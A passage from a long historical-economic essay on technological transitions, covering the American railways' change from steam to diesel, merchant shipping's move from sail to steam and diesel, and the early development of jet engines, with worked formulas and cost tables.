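Much of this difference came from comparing new diesels with worn-out steam engines. American railways had bought few locomotives during the Depression and the war, and by 1945 more than 40 per cent of their fleet dated from before 1915. In 1946 the New York Central ran its most modern steam locomotives against diesels on the same work. Agnew reports that the steam engines could cover 26,226 miles a month and the diesels 27,496, a difference of 5 per cent. Few railways could use that much mileage anyway. In 1957 the average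 American diesel locomotive ran about 7,200 miles a month.

Diesels almost eliminated the cost of supplying locomotives with water. A large steam locomotive could boil away more than 70,000 pounds of water in an hour, and railways had to treat the water first to prevent scale in the boiler tubes, which wasted heat. Churella puts the national water bill at $50 million in 1937. The Santa Fe railway, which hauled over a million gallons a day by tank car to one dry station in Arizona, became an important early customer for diesels.

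The two machines also pulled differently. Pull, power and speed are related by

*T* = 375 *P* / *V*

where *T* is the pull in pounds, *P* the power in horsepower and *V* the speed in miles per hour. A diesel with electric motors delivers nearly its full power at any speed, so its pull is greatest when the train is slow. With 2,000 horsepower at the wheels it can exert 75,000 pounds at 10 mph, if the wheels grip, but only 15,000 at 50 mph. A steam locomotive reaches full power only at high speed, when its pistons take in steam most often.

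The diesel's wheels also slip less, because electric motors turn them steadily rather than in surges. All this suited the diesel to yards and steep gradients, but steam had the advantage on fast trains. Brown compared two locomotives with the same weight on their driving wheels and found that the steam engine pulled twice as hard above 20 mph.

Railways made up for the diesel's lack of power by coupling several units together under one driver, whereas two steam locomotives on the same train needed two crews. But this saved less labour than either the railways or the unions had expected. The unions failed to win an extra man for the engine room of multiple-unit diesels, but the fireman stayed on, even though diesels had no fire to tend. Brown thought that removing him from yard locomotives alone would save nearly $100 million a year. Agnew found no marked loss of jobs among drivers and firemen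 by 1952. The boilermakers in the repair shops suffered most.

### Brown's dissent

By the late 1950s most American railway managers considered the question closed. Some advocates claimed diesels earned 30 per cent a year on the money invested in them. Brown, a consulting engineer in New York, thought the advocates credited the diesel with savings that had other causes. Railways had been closing branch lines, dropping short trains and shrinking their fleets since the 1920s because they were losing traffic to the roads.

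He therefore compared the actual cost of the diesels in 1957 with the cost of an imaginary fleet of modern steam locomotives of the same average age. The railways had 18,959 main-line diesel units and used an average of 2.41 per train, so he counted them as 7,870 complete locomotives. He assumed that diesels were available 90 per cent of the time and steam locomotives 60 per cent, so the steam fleet would need 1.5 times as many locomotives, or about 11,800. He then estimated what these would have cost to buy, fuel, repair and staff. The table gives his results in millions of dollars for 1957.

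| | Main line | Yards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesels' saving in running costs | 49.7 | 87.3 | 137.0 |
| Diesels' extra depreciation and interest | 121.3 | 44.2 | 165.5 |
| Net gain or loss from diesels | −71.6 | +43.1 | −28.5 |

Diesels were cheaper to run but cost more to buy, and on Brown's figures they lasted about half as long. He concluded that they had been worth the money in the yards but had "added to the financial burden of the railways" on the main line. He did not want steam back, and in his reply to the discussion he said that the diesel's overall economic performance was about equal to steam's.

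Several engineers disputed the price Brown had assumed for the hypothetical steam locomotives, which was the 1929 price multiplied by 1.49 for inflation. T. T. Lambe calculated that if the price had tripled instead, diesels would have come out $99 million ahead. Brown answered this well by pointing out that railways had bought 132 new steam locomotives between 1949 and 1953 at an average of $44 per horsepower, close to the $45 he had assumed. However, that average relied on his own estimates of the engines' horsepower.

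The assumption that diesels had a short life was harder to defend. J. E. Owen pointed out that if both types lost value at the same rate, the main-line loss of $71.6 million became a gain of $11 million. Brown replied with records showing that railways did retire diesels about 12 to 14 years after buying them. H. G. McClean, who had worked on the change to diesels in America and abroad, attributed the early retirements to improvements in new locomotives. Manufacturers were raising capacity by 3 or 4 per cent a year, so an owner might gain by scrapping a diesel that still had years of work in it. A short life may therefore be a sign of fast improvement rather than poor construction, and we can't tell which from the retirement records.

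McClean also questioned the fuel bill, and Agnew's statistics support him. Brown calculated that diesel fuel on the main line cost 79 per cent as much as coal for the same work. In the 1949 freight figures it cost only 47 per cent as much. At that ratio the imaginary steam fleet would have burned about $280 million more coal than Brown assumed, ten times his final difference of $28.5 million. The 1949 ratio overstates the diesels' advantage, because they had the best runs and were compared with many old steam engines. But adding little more than a tenth of that $280 million to the steam fleet's coal bill would reverse Brown's overall result.

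Some of his other assumptions helped the diesel. He charged interest at only 2 per cent, which favours whichever machine costs more to buy, and the New York Central's trial suggests that modern steam engines were available for much more than 60 per cent of the time. His net figure is also only 1.4 per cent of the $2,026 million he calculated for steam, and he conceded that his steam figures might be wrong by "a few per cent either way". His figures therefore cannot show which fleet was cheaper, but they make it hard to believe in a 30 per cent return, at least compared with new steam engines.

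McGee's reply went to the other extreme, crediting diesels with savings of about $1,200 million a year, enough to pay for the whole fleet in a little over three years. He reached this figure largely by comparing the railways of the 1950s with those of the 1940s, so it includes the effects of longer hauls, better signals and the other changes that Brown had tried to separate out.

The best evidence against Brown is the Norfolk and Western, a railway that carried coal, had every reason to burn it, and ran a fleet of modern steam locomotives that engineers around the world admired. It kept good records of its costs and could study every railway that had already switched to diesel. It bought its first diesel in 1955 and decided in 1958 to convert completely. Its president later called the change a major factor in the company's improved performance. By 1958 American manufacturers no longer built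 steam locomotives, which must have made the decision easier, but this railway cannot have been misled by a comparison with worn-out engines.

### How the leading builder lost the market

The American Locomotive Company, or ALCo, was a leading builder of steam locomotives and an early builder of diesels. It helped produce a diesel for yard work in 1924, after New York State banned steam from Manhattan, and in 1935 it sold 83 per cent of the diesels made in the United States. A year later its share was 23 per cent. Electro-Motive, a firm with five employees in 1925 that General Motors bought in 1930, had opened a factory in Illinois and taken most of the market.

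Churella argues that ALCo had technology as good as Electro-Motive's and enough money to compete. Its managers had spent their careers in steam, building small batches to each railway's specifications and selling them through personal contacts. They treated the diesel as a sideline for loyal customers. Electro-Motive sold standard designs, kept spare parts in stock and bypassed the operating officials who loved steam, selling instead to the finance officials who paid for locomotives. ALCo built its last steam locomotive in 1948 and left the industry in 1969.

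In 1938 its president, William Dickerman, said that the diesel's possibilities were "already fixed and known", while those of steam were not. He was right that steam could still improve, but he was wrong about the diesel, which he judged by its performance at an early stage of its development.

### Overtaken before it reached its limit

In a note on Foster's S-curve, Churella claims that steam in the 1920s was already at "the absolute outer limit of its technological capabilities". The record of the next twenty years contradicts this. Maximum power more than tripled between 1915 and 1935 and kept rising afterwards, and if Wardale was even half right about the QJ, efficiency could still have improved a great deal too. The biggest American engines were close to a size limit, but bridges and curves imposed that limit, not steam technology.

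Steam locomotives were still well below their maximum possible efficiency when railways replaced them. Railways switched because diesels already exceeded that maximum and needed less water, less attention and less reserve capacity. Nobody built a third-generation steam locomotive and ran it against a diesel, so the cost of running one in daily service is unknown. A builder would have had to pay for years of development to produce a steam locomotive little more than half as efficient as the diesels railways could already buy.

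## How did ships pass from sail to steam and on to diesel?

Merchant shipping took most of the nineteenth century to change from sail to steam, whereas American railways changed from steam to diesel in about twenty years. In the 1820s steamers ran regular short services around Britain, carrying mainly mail, passengers, livestock and perishable goods. But the British sailing fleet was at its largest in the 1860s and carried more than half of the country's overseas trade until the mid-1870s, according to Gresham College's *An Engine of Commerce?*.

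Steamships were much faster than sailing ships, but most cargo did not need to arrive quickly. In *From Sail to Steam*, Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau (2025) used the records of nearly 70,000 voyages from the port of Barcelona to estimate that steam cut travel times by 61 to 70 per cent. In *Freight Rates and Productivity Gains in British Tramp Shipping 1869-1950*, Shah Mohammed and Williamson (2003) studied tramp ships, which carried coal, grain and other cheap bulk goods and kept to no fixed route or timetable. They concluded that customers in this trade paid nothing extra for speed. To win their business, a steamer had to carry goods more cheaply than a sailing ship, which needed no fuel.

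### Coal in place of cargo

A steamer has to carry its fuel, and each ton of coal on board leaves room for one ton less of cargo. The coal for a voyage, in long tons of 2,240 pounds, weighs

*c* × *P* × *D* / (2,240 × *v*)

where *c* is the coal burned per horsepower-hour in pounds, *P* the engine's power in horsepower, *D* the distance in nautical miles and *v* the speed in knots. The Cunard company's first Atlantic steamer, the *Britannia* of 1840, had 710 horsepower, made 8.5 knots and burned 5.1 pounds per horsepower-hour. By this formula she needed 570 tons of coal to cross 3,000 miles of ocean. GG Archives' *Coal Used in Steamships*, a magazine article of 1887, lists the same amount of coal, next to a cargo of only 224 tons. Even a steamship built in 1855 needed about 40 per cent of its cargo space for coal on an Atlantic crossing, according to *Break-Even Distance between Sail and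 Steam, 1850-1890*.

The table below assumes an imaginary steamer with 1,000 horsepower and a speed of 10 knots, which can carry 2,000 tons of coal and cargo combined and does not refuel on the way. The coal rates are historical. The rate for the early single-stage engine, over 4 pounds, comes from the magazine Sea History (1992), and Shah Mohammed and Williamson collected the rates for 1871 and 1914. The 1891 figure is an average for 28 steamers at sea, from the engineer Alfred Blechynden's survey, *A Review of Marine Engineering During the Past Decade* (1891).

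| Coal per horsepower-hour | Typical of | Coal for 3,000 miles (tons) | Coal for 12,000 miles (tons) | Distance at which coal fills a fifth of the load (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 lb | *Britannia*, 1840 | 683 | 2,732 | 1,760 |
| 4 lb | Single-stage engine | 536 | 2,143 | 2,240 |
| 2.1 lb | 1871 | 281 | 1,125 | 4,270 |
| 1.52 lb | 1891 | 204 | 814 | 5,890 |
| 1.25 lb | 1914 | 167 | 670 | 7,170 |

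On a voyage of 12,000 miles, roughly the distance from Britain to Australia around the Cape of Good Hope, the ship would need more coal than it could carry if its engine burned 4 pounds per horsepower-hour. At 2.1 pounds it would have room for 875 tons of cargo, and at 1.25 pounds for 1,330. Better engines opened longer routes because a ship that burns coal at half the rate can go twice as far before coal takes up the same share of its load.

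Owners could also save coal by going slowly. The power needed to drive a ship rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so the coal burned per mile rises with the square. Cunard's *Persia* of 1855 burned only 3.8 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour but needed 1,400 tons to cross the Atlantic, because she made 13.1 knots. At 8.5 knots, the speed of the much smaller *Britannia*, she would have needed only about 590 tons. Cunard had used most of the gain in fuel efficiency to go faster, since speed earned it money from passengers and mail. A cargo ship's owner could use the same gain to reach a more distant port.

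Steamers could take on more coal at stations along the way, but that coal usually came from Britain, often on sailing ships. *The Collier Problem* quotes an estimate that the shipping line P&O needed 170 sailing ships to supply coal to its 50 steamships. Because the coal had to be shipped out, it cost more the farther a steamer was from Britain, and long steam routes depended for a time on cheap sailing ships.

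### Routes changed one at a time

Steamers became competitive across the Atlantic in the 1860s, reached South Asia in the 1870s and were commercially viable as far as Singapore and Hong Kong by the 1890s, according to *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam*. The economic historian Knick Harley's estimates help explain why steamers could compete on very long routes so soon after moderately long ones. He put a steamer's costs in the early 1870s at £100 per million ton-miles on voyages of 1,000 miles, £111 on 5,000 miles and £114 on 10,000. If sailing ships charged the same per mile at both of the longer distances, a steamer that could match them at 5,000 miles needed to cut its costs by less than 3 per cent more to match them at 10,000.

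Distance was only one of the things that determined when steamers took over a route. Riga is much closer to Britain than New York is, but Shah Mohammed and Williamson report that steamers took over the Riga route later than the New York route. Owners had long sent their older and slower vessels to the Baltic, and at the turn of the century about a fifth of the ships in its timber trade still had sails. The Alexandria route changed early because the Mediterranean winds were unreliable. The Bombay route changed after the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and removed the long detour around Africa, which shortened the voyage while engines were also improving.

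Some ships used both technologies. The *Great Britain* was launched in 1843 as an iron steamer with auxiliary sails, and several refits turned it into a sailing ship with an auxiliary engine. It then carried passengers and freight around the world for more than twenty years, on sailing-ship routes where other steamers could not make a profit.

Shah Mohammed and Williamson estimate that lower coal consumption directly accounted for only about a tenth of the productivity gains on the routes they studied between the early 1870s and the late 1880s. Larger ships and greater carrying capacity contributed more. These estimates are consistent with the argument that high coal consumption had kept steamers off long routes earlier, because they mostly cover a period when steamers already worked the routes studied, and they count coal's effect on fuel bills separately from its effect on cargo space.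 Harley (1988), in *Ocean Freight Rates and Productivity, 1740–1913*, found that British freight rates fell only modestly before 1850 and then rapidly as metal steamships came into use.

### Improvements inside the steamship

The first ocean steamers had paddle wheels. Cunard built screw-driven ships for the Mediterranean in 1852 but launched another Atlantic paddle steamer, the *Scotia*, ten years later because passengers preferred paddles. The screw replaced the paddle wheel, but for the steamship as a whole this was development, since an engine still drove the ship by pushing water backwards.

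The compound engine was development at either level. In an ordinary steam engine of the time, steam expanded in a single cylinder, which heated up when fresh steam entered and cooled as the steam expanded. Some of the next steam to enter then condensed on the cool metal before doing any work. A compound engine expands the steam first in a small cylinder and then in a larger one, so the temperature of each cylinder changes less. With steam at 60 pounds per square inch, compound engines needed 2 pounds of coal or less per horsepower-hour, about half as much as earlier engines.

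Jonathan Hornblower had the idea for the compound engine in 1781, but it had little value at sea while ships used steam at very low pressure. Raising the pressure required better condensers and boilers. Early condensers mixed seawater with the used steam, so salt water went back into the boiler and the crew had to keep draining off hot brine. Surface condensers kept the two apart and returned fresh water to the boiler. Cylindrical boilers, and later steel ones, could hold much higher pressures than the old box-shaped iron boilers. The Pacific Steam Navigation Company adopted the compound engine in 1856 and was almost alone in using it for the next fourteen years.

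Higher pressure also raised the engine's maximum possible efficiency, because water boils at a higher temperature under pressure. The *Britannia*'s steam was at about 114°C. With a condenser at 40°C, the heat-engine formula in the first section gives a maximum efficiency of 19 per cent. At the average pressure in Blechynden's survey, the steam was at about 188°C and the maximum was 32 per cent. If a pound of good coal contains about 14,000 British thermal units of heat, the actual efficiencies were about 3.6 and 12 per cent. Engineers had more than tripled efficiency in fifty years, but it was still well below the maximum.

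Triple expansion, which adds a third cylinder, took longer to become reliable than its designers hoped. The *Propontis* was fitted with a triple-expansion engine in 1874, but her boilers failed. The *Aberdeen* of 1881 was more successful, and by 1885 a large share of new marine engines were triple-expansion. GG Archives describes two otherwise identical passenger ships on the same route, one with a compound engine and the other with a triple-expansion engine at higher pressure. The compound ship burned 1,200 tons more coal over an 84-day round voyage.

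Marine engineers generally felt at meetings in 1872 and again in 1881 that "something like a finality had been reached" in their work, according to GG Archives. Sir Frederick Bramwell strongly opposed the idea at the 1872 meeting, according to Chest of Books' *On The Progress And Development Of The Marine Engine*, a summary of an 1881 paper.

Coal consumption was 2.11 pounds per horsepower-hour in 1872, 1.83 in 1881 and 1.52 in 1891, so it fell slightly faster after 1881. Shah Mohammed and Williamson's later figures, 1.25 pounds in 1914 and about 1 pound in the late 1930s, imply that the annual improvement then halved, from nearly 2 per cent to a little under 1. These numbers come from several sources and are only roughly comparable. Blechynden also warned that ships' logs usually overstated engine power, which makes coal consumption per horsepower look too low. As a check that didn't depend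 on engine power, he compared the coal ships burned with their size and speed, and found a saving of 21 per cent between about 1881 and 1890. He expected further progress but thought it might slow, "because advance becomes more difficult of achievement as perfection is more nearly approached".

The turbine was a bigger change. It replaced the piston engine with blades on a shaft, which steam turns directly, though the ship kept its boilers, condensers and propellers. Turbines work best at high speed, but a ship's propeller wastes power if it turns too fast, so engineers eventually put gears between the two. According to *Fuel Consumption*, a page on the naval technology website NavWeaps, piston engines were still better in ships slower than about 14 knots. Some ships used both, with exhaust steam from the piston engines driving a turbine on a separate shaft. In one case this cut fuel consumption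 by 12 per cent. Turbines became common in fast liners and warships, while many slow cargo ships kept piston engines.

### Did competition from steam improve sailing ships?

Sailing ships also improved during the nineteenth century, and S. C. Gilfillan in 1935 and W. H. Ward in 1967 credited the threat from steam. Ward claimed that sailing ships improved more in the fifty years after the steamship appeared than in the previous three hundred. He called this the sailing-ship effect, a term now used whenever an old technology is supposed to have improved faster because a rival appeared. If Ward was right, shipbuilders could have improved sailing ships sooner but didn't until they had to compete with steam.

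*The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2021) defines the effect as improvements to an older technology that people "intentionally" seek as a new competing technology emerges. To establish that this happened with ships, a historian must show that sailing ships improved faster after steamers became a threat, and that the threat caused the faster improvement.

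*The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition* (Howells, 2002) re-examined two cases, including the sailing ship, that earlier writers had treated as model examples of such a deliberate response, and found it in neither. Howells argued that sailing ships and steamers mostly served different markets in the 1860s and 1870s, so builders may have improved sailing ships to compete with one another rather than with steamers. His 2000 working paper had concluded that such responses are probably rare, if they exist at all. Two cases are too few to show that, but they were the main evidence that such responses occur.

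In *The “sailing ship effect”*, Mendonça (2013) found from quantitative evidence and a systematic review of maritime history that sailing merchant ships modernised before the steamship became an effective competitor. Sail also had reasons to improve besides competition from steam. The economist Hatton studied voyages to colonial Australia and found that larger, clipper-style ships shortened the journey because they were faster on any given course and could make better use of the shorter great-circle route.

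Two statistical studies measured technical progress by the average tonnage of British ships each year. *Modeling insurgent-incumbent dynamics* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2018) covers 1814 to 1865, and *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2022) covers 1865 to 1914. Both begin with a standard test of whether last year's growth in one type of ship, sail or steam, helps to predict this year's growth in the other. This test found no link in either period.

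They then tried a method that can detect less regular relationships. For each type of ship, they sorted the years into five equal groups, from very slow growth to very fast, and estimated whether one type's group in one year helped to predict the other's group the next year. Up to 1865, growth in sailing ships helped to predict growth in steamers, but not the reverse. After 1865, growth in steamers helped to predict growth in sailing ships.

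The later result is weak evidence for a sailing-ship effect. With five groups for each type of ship, there are 25 possible combinations, and fifty years of data provide only about two observations for each. The test also shows only that steam's growth helps predict sail's, not that faster growth in one led to faster growth in the other. Damásio and Mendonça also point out that new hull materials and construction methods made both types of ship larger, so one may have followed the other for reasons unrelated to competition.

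Average tonnage is also a doubtful measure of improvement. If steamers first took over the short routes that small sailing ships worked, and owners scrapped the small ships, the average sailing ship would get bigger even if nobody had built a better one.

De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, reach the opposite conclusion from Mendonça. Their new statistical analysis supports the effect in the original case of sail against steam. They describe a contest that lasted about sixty years, during which sail made unexpectedly large advances.

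Much of the disagreement probably depends on when steam began to compete with sail. If it began with the early steamers of the 1820s or 1830s, the better sailing ships of the 1850s could have been a response. If it began in the 1860s, when steamers could first compete for long-distance cargo, those ships came too early to be a response. Builders might have prepared for competition from steam before losing any customers to it, but showing this would require evidence of their intentions, such as letters or company records, which statistics on ships can't provide.

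Sailing ships were still improving when steamers became serious competitors. They may have been closer to a limit by about 1900, when the largest steel sailing ships needed so much canvas that crews found them hard to handle and dangerous in storms. By then sail had already lost most of its trade. Its main disadvantage was its dependence on the wind, which a better hull or rig could reduce but not remove.

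### From steam to diesel

The Danish *Selandia*, one of the first large ocean-going ships with diesel engines, entered service in 1912. The diesel replaced the steam engine, but pistons still turned the screw.

Diesels used much less fuel than steam engines. At 1 pound of coal per horsepower-hour, the steam engines of the late 1930s were about 18 per cent efficient. A diesel that matched the best locomotive figures in the previous section, at 30 per cent, would need about 0.45 pounds of oil. Part of this saving came from the oil itself, which contains more energy per pound than coal. Steamers could burn oil too, and an oil-fired steam engine of the same 18 per cent efficiency would need about 0.75 pounds. On the imaginary 12,000-mile voyage in the table above, the steamer would burn 536 tons of coal or 402 tons of oil, and the diesel ship would burn 241 tons of oil. Burning oil under the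 boiler also meant that no one had to shovel coal, so a shipowner could get some of the diesel's benefits without buying one.

British owners, who had led the change to steam, were slow to adopt the diesel. Shah Mohammed and Williamson discuss several explanations. The historian Griffiths argues that owners sympathised with the coal industry and believed that British shipping depended on coal exports, which gave their ships an outbound cargo. Others point to conservatism or a lack of capital. Owners had also bought too many second-hand ships in the boom after the First World War, and much of the fleet then stood idle. An owner with unused steamers had little reason to order a new motor ship, even if its engine was better.

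Steam turbines lasted longest in large, powerful ships. They burned more fuel than diesels, and when the price of oil roughly quadrupled in the 1970s, that extra fuel became too expensive. Most owners of large tankers and container ships then chose diesels as well, even though the turbine had not reached a new technical limit.

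## Why did engineers start on jets while piston engines were still improving?

Railways and shipowners gave up steam when they could already buy something better. But when Frank Whittle, an officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, no jet aircraft existed and piston-engined ones were improving fast. In Lienhard's table of air speeds, propeller aircraft with piston engines go from 233 mph in 1925 to 407 mph in 1931. NASA's *A Wartime Necessity* (2024) puts their peak in the Second World War, when they came to fly as high, as far and as fast as they ever would. (Racing pilots later got a little more speed out of modified wartime fighters.) Whittle started about ten years before that peak because he expected propellers to fail at speeds that aircraft had not yet reached.

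### The propeller's limit

The tip of a propeller blade moves forward with the aircraft and round in a circle at the same time, so it always moves faster than the aircraft does. Its speed through the air is

*V*<sub>tip</sub> = √(*V*² + (π*nD*)²)

where *V* is the flight speed, *n* the number of turns per second and *D* the propeller's diameter. As the tip nears the speed of sound, the air stops flowing smoothly around it. Drag rises sharply, lift falls, and the propeller turns less of the engine's power into thrust.

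The table is for a propeller 3.3 m across, turning 1,430 times a minute at a height of about 6,000 m, where sound travels at 316 m/s. The Mach number is a speed divided by the speed of sound. The last column shows how slowly the propeller would have to turn to keep its tips at Mach 0.9.

| Flight speed | Tip speed | Tip Mach number | Turns per minute for Mach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m/s (360 km/h) | 267 m/s | 0.84 | 1,540 |
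| 165 m/s (594 km/h) | 297 m/s | 0.94 | 1,340 |
| 200 m/s (720 km/h) | 318 m/s | 1.01 | 1,170 |
| 250 m/s (900 km/h) | 351 m/s | 1.11 | 785 |

At 720 km/h the propeller tips are already moving faster than sound, although the aircraft is flying at less than two thirds of the speed of sound. A slower-turning propeller puts off this problem, but it has to push harder on the air with every turn to use the same power, so it needs more or wider blades and a heavier gearbox. The power needed also rises roughly with the cube of speed, as it does for ships, so at a given height an aircraft needs about eight times the power to fly twice as fast, even if its propeller stays efficient.

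The propeller causes this limit, not the piston engine. The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Gas Turbine Propulsion* notes that a turboprop, which drives a propeller with a gas turbine, has the same problem at its blade tips. The limit is also less sharp than it seemed in 1930. The Soviet Tu-95 bomber of the 1950s exceeded 800 km/h with large, slow-turning propellers, but it needed very powerful gas turbines to turn them.

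### A failure calculated in advance

Edward Constant's history of the turbojet attributes its origin to a "presumptive anomaly", his term for a scientific reason to expect that a technology that still works well will fail under future conditions or be surpassed by something else. *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons* (Budrass, 2018) summarises the argument for jets. By 1930, research on supersonic airflow suggested that propellers and ordinary wings would become much less efficient at high speed. A turbojet would also become more efficient as it went faster.

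In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas drives a turbine and then leaves through a nozzle at high speed. The turbine's only important function is to turn the compressor. When the aircraft flies fast, its motion rams air into the intake and does part of the compression.

A jet also keeps most of its thrust as the aircraft speeds up, while a propeller's thrust falls. Von Ohain's engine of 1939 produced about 1,100 pounds of thrust. By the formula for locomotives, *T* = 375 *P* / *V*, that thrust delivered 440 horsepower at 150 mph and would have delivered 1,467 at 500 mph. To match it at 500 mph, a piston engine with an 80 per cent efficient propeller would have needed more than 1,800 horsepower.

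Hans von Ohain, a physicist at Göttingen, took his turbojet design to the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel. A Heinkel aircraft made the first turbojet flight in August 1939, and Whittle's engine first flew in May 1941. *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* agrees with Constant that both men saw that high-speed flight would need a replacement for the propeller. Constant adds two other Germans, Helmut Schelp of the Air Ministry and Herbert Wagner of the Junkers company, and argues that all four understood aerodynamics but came from outside the aircraft-engine industry. Engine specialists knew how to improve piston engines and had less reason to think about what happened at the propeller's blade tips.

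### Why most experts rejected jets

The best-known early calculation about jets was unfavorable. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards concluded that jet propulsion would never be of practical value, even to the military. He estimated that a jet would burn four times as much fuel as a conventional engine for the same thrust, according to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of work at the US government's Langley aeronautical laboratory.

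Buckingham assumed a flying speed of 250 mph, the highest that anyone then had in view. Speed matters so much here because of propulsive efficiency, the share of the energy given to the air that does useful work on the aircraft. Suppose that an engine takes in a kilogram of air each second at the flight speed *V* and throws it out at *V*<sub>j</sub>. Its thrust is *V*<sub>j</sub> − *V*, and the useful power is the thrust times the flight speed. The air gains kinetic energy of ½(*V*<sub>j</sub>² − *V*²). Dividing the first by the second gives

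propulsive efficiency = 2 / (1 + *V*<sub>j</sub> / *V*)

A jet with an exhaust speed of 600 m/s has a propulsive efficiency of 31 per cent at 250 mph and 54 per cent at 500 mph. So a jet that was far too inefficient for the aircraft of 1923 could be a reasonable choice for a much faster one.

His other mistake was to assume that an aircraft's turbine would be as heavy as those in factories. According to McCutcheon (2023), in *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)*, industrial turbines weighed about 13 pounds per horsepower, which put US Army planners off the idea too. At that weight, a 1,000-horsepower engine would weigh nearly six tons, about ten times as much as a good piston engine. But factories had no reason to pay for light turbines, so the existing ones were poor evidence of how light a turbine could be. Ships were a more obvious use for heavy machinery, and in June 1940 a committee sent the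 US Navy a report on that use, the National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940).

Langley's staff accepted Buckingham's conclusion for more than fifteen years. In 1928 its chief engineer turned down further work on jets "with the possible exception" of very fast military aircraft, where jets did turn out to matter. Rejecting jets made sense for the laboratory's customers at the time, because American airlines were trying to fly reliably at 100 to 200 mph. In 1939 the aerodynamicist Eastman Jacobs ordered a new calculation for aircraft flying at 500 mph, which his colleague Albert Sherman carried out. At a meeting in April 1940, staff agreed that jets now looked promising enough to justify experiments.

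Jacobs's group then built a hybrid in which a piston engine drove a fan inside a duct, and burners behind the fan heated the air to produce a jet. This would have kept the piston engine but removed the open propeller. The test rig burned three gallons of petrol a second. Sherman proposed a variant as a booster for a bomber, which he expected to raise the top speed from 350 to 400 mph and increase fuel consumption "by the order of only 300 percent". The armed services already knew about Whittle's engine but had kept it secret from the laboratory. They refused to build an aircraft around the hybrid, and the project ended in March 1943.

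Langley's engineers did the right calculation about ten years after Whittle and then chose the option that changed the existing engine least. Even people who expected the propeller to fail could not tell from that which replacement would work.

### Objections to Constant's account

Engineers may have relied less on prediction than Constant's idea of a presumptive anomaly suggests. *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1982) reports that dissatisfaction with the piston engine was already widely recognised in aviation in 1935. If so, some of the motive for developing jets came from experience with piston engines. This weakens Constant's argument more for von Ohain, who started in the mid-1930s, than for Whittle in 1930.

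Von Ohain's work in Germany can't count as fully independent confirmation that the calculation pointed to the jet, because Whittle's patent became public in April 1931. The University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* says that the German Trade Commission in London bought copies, which then went to German research establishments and manufacturers. For this reason, IMechE's *Thesis on the development of the jet engine* raises the question of whether the German work was independent. The patent's circulation doesn't prove that von Ohain used it.

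The historian Hermione Giffard's more basic objection is that Constant and most other writers look at invention and neglect production. In *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, she argues that established firms such as Rolls-Royce and de Havilland were more successful than outsiders such as Whittle at turning the idea into a usable engine. Germany had built almost 6,500 turbojets by the end of the war and Britain about 745, so Germany's reasons for building them matter a good deal.

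*What is technical success?* (Giffard, 2018) describes the jet as a simpler and cheaper substitute for very complex piston engines. On this account, propeller tips had little to do with its adoption. The German air force would have kept its high-powered piston engines if they had not been so costly to make and improve. It accepted a jet it knew was worse in some crucial respects, partly because slave labourers could build it in concentration camps. One weakness was durability. Russell's *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, a review of Giffard's book, gives the German Jumo 004 jet engine 25 hours between overhauls, against 150 for the British Welland jet engine.

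Budrass disputes much of this. He points out that the German Air Ministry took a strong interest in jets from 1939, well before the shortages became desperate, and he doubts that prisoners could have built such a sophisticated machine under death-camp conditions. Giffard replies that the study he cites concerns companies that made no jet engines, and that other historians have documented complex production in the camps. Her argument is stronger on that point. But the ministry's early interest is hard to reconcile with any account in which shortages explain the whole German programme.

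Budrass makes a stronger point about Britain, where he thinks Giffard's own evidence supports Constant. The ministry in charge of aircraft production backed the turbojet only as long as it did not interfere with conventional engines. The order for an experimental airframe went to a firm with no crucial war work, and had low priority even there. An industry that gave the turbojet so little priority is unlikely to have started work on it by itself.

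Constant's explanation of why a few people began work on jets in the 1930s holds up reasonably well for Whittle. Giffard explains why the German government put unfinished jets into mass production in the 1940s. If she is right, it switched to save labour and materials and accepted worse performance on several measures, which doesn't fit the usual claim about limits.

### The last large piston engines

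Piston engines kept improving during and after the war because air forces still depended on them. Benjamin Pinkel, who led engine analysis at Langley, recalled the military telling the laboratory in late 1942 that the war "would be fought with five reciprocating engines" and that work on jets could stop. One of the five, the Wright 3350, had 18 cylinders in two rings of nine.

After the war Wright developed it into the Turbo-Compound. Much of the energy in a piston engine's fuel leaves with the exhaust, so Wright put three small turbines in the exhaust and connected them to the crankshaft through gears and fluid couplings. This added a good deal of power without burning more fuel. The engine powered the last big propeller airliners, the Lockheed Super Constellation and the Douglas DC-7, and used less fuel than the early jets.

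Each improvement of this kind added parts that could break. Suppose that one cylinder and its valves, plugs and piston have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour. An 18-cylinder engine would then have a failure about every 560 hours, and an airliner with four of these engines would have one about every 140 hours, not counting failures in the turbines and gears. The largest American piston engine to go into wide service, made by Pratt & Whitney, had 28 cylinders with two spark plugs each, so mechanics had 224 plugs to look after on a four-engined aircraft.

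*Aero Propulsion* (1991), a USAF Test Pilot School textbook, explains that the basic gas turbine, unlike a piston engine, has only one major moving part, the shaft with its compressor and turbine. It also says that the piston engine "has reached its ultimate size and horsepower". This limit was practical. Engineers could have added more cylinders, but airlines and air forces could now buy the same power in a lighter engine that needed less attention. Manufacturers still fit piston engines to small, slow aircraft, where a propeller works well and a gas turbine costs too much.

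### From turbojet to turbofan

The first jet airliners had turbojets, which waste fuel because they throw out a small amount of air very fast. An airliner flying at 250 m/s with an exhaust speed of 600 m/s has a propulsive efficiency of 59 per cent. Lowering the exhaust speed to 350 m/s raises the efficiency to 83 per cent, so the engine gives the air 29 per cent less energy for the same thrust.

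The engine with the slower exhaust has to move three and a half times as much air for the same thrust, because each kilogram of air per second gives only 100 newtons (350 − 250) instead of 350 (600 − 250). In a turbofan, the turbine also drives a large fan at the front, and most of the fan's air goes around the hot core of the engine instead of through it. The bypass ratio is the amount of air that goes around the core divided by the amount that goes through it. The Society of Flight Test Engineers gives a range from less than 1, in engines for fast military aircraft, to 11 or more.

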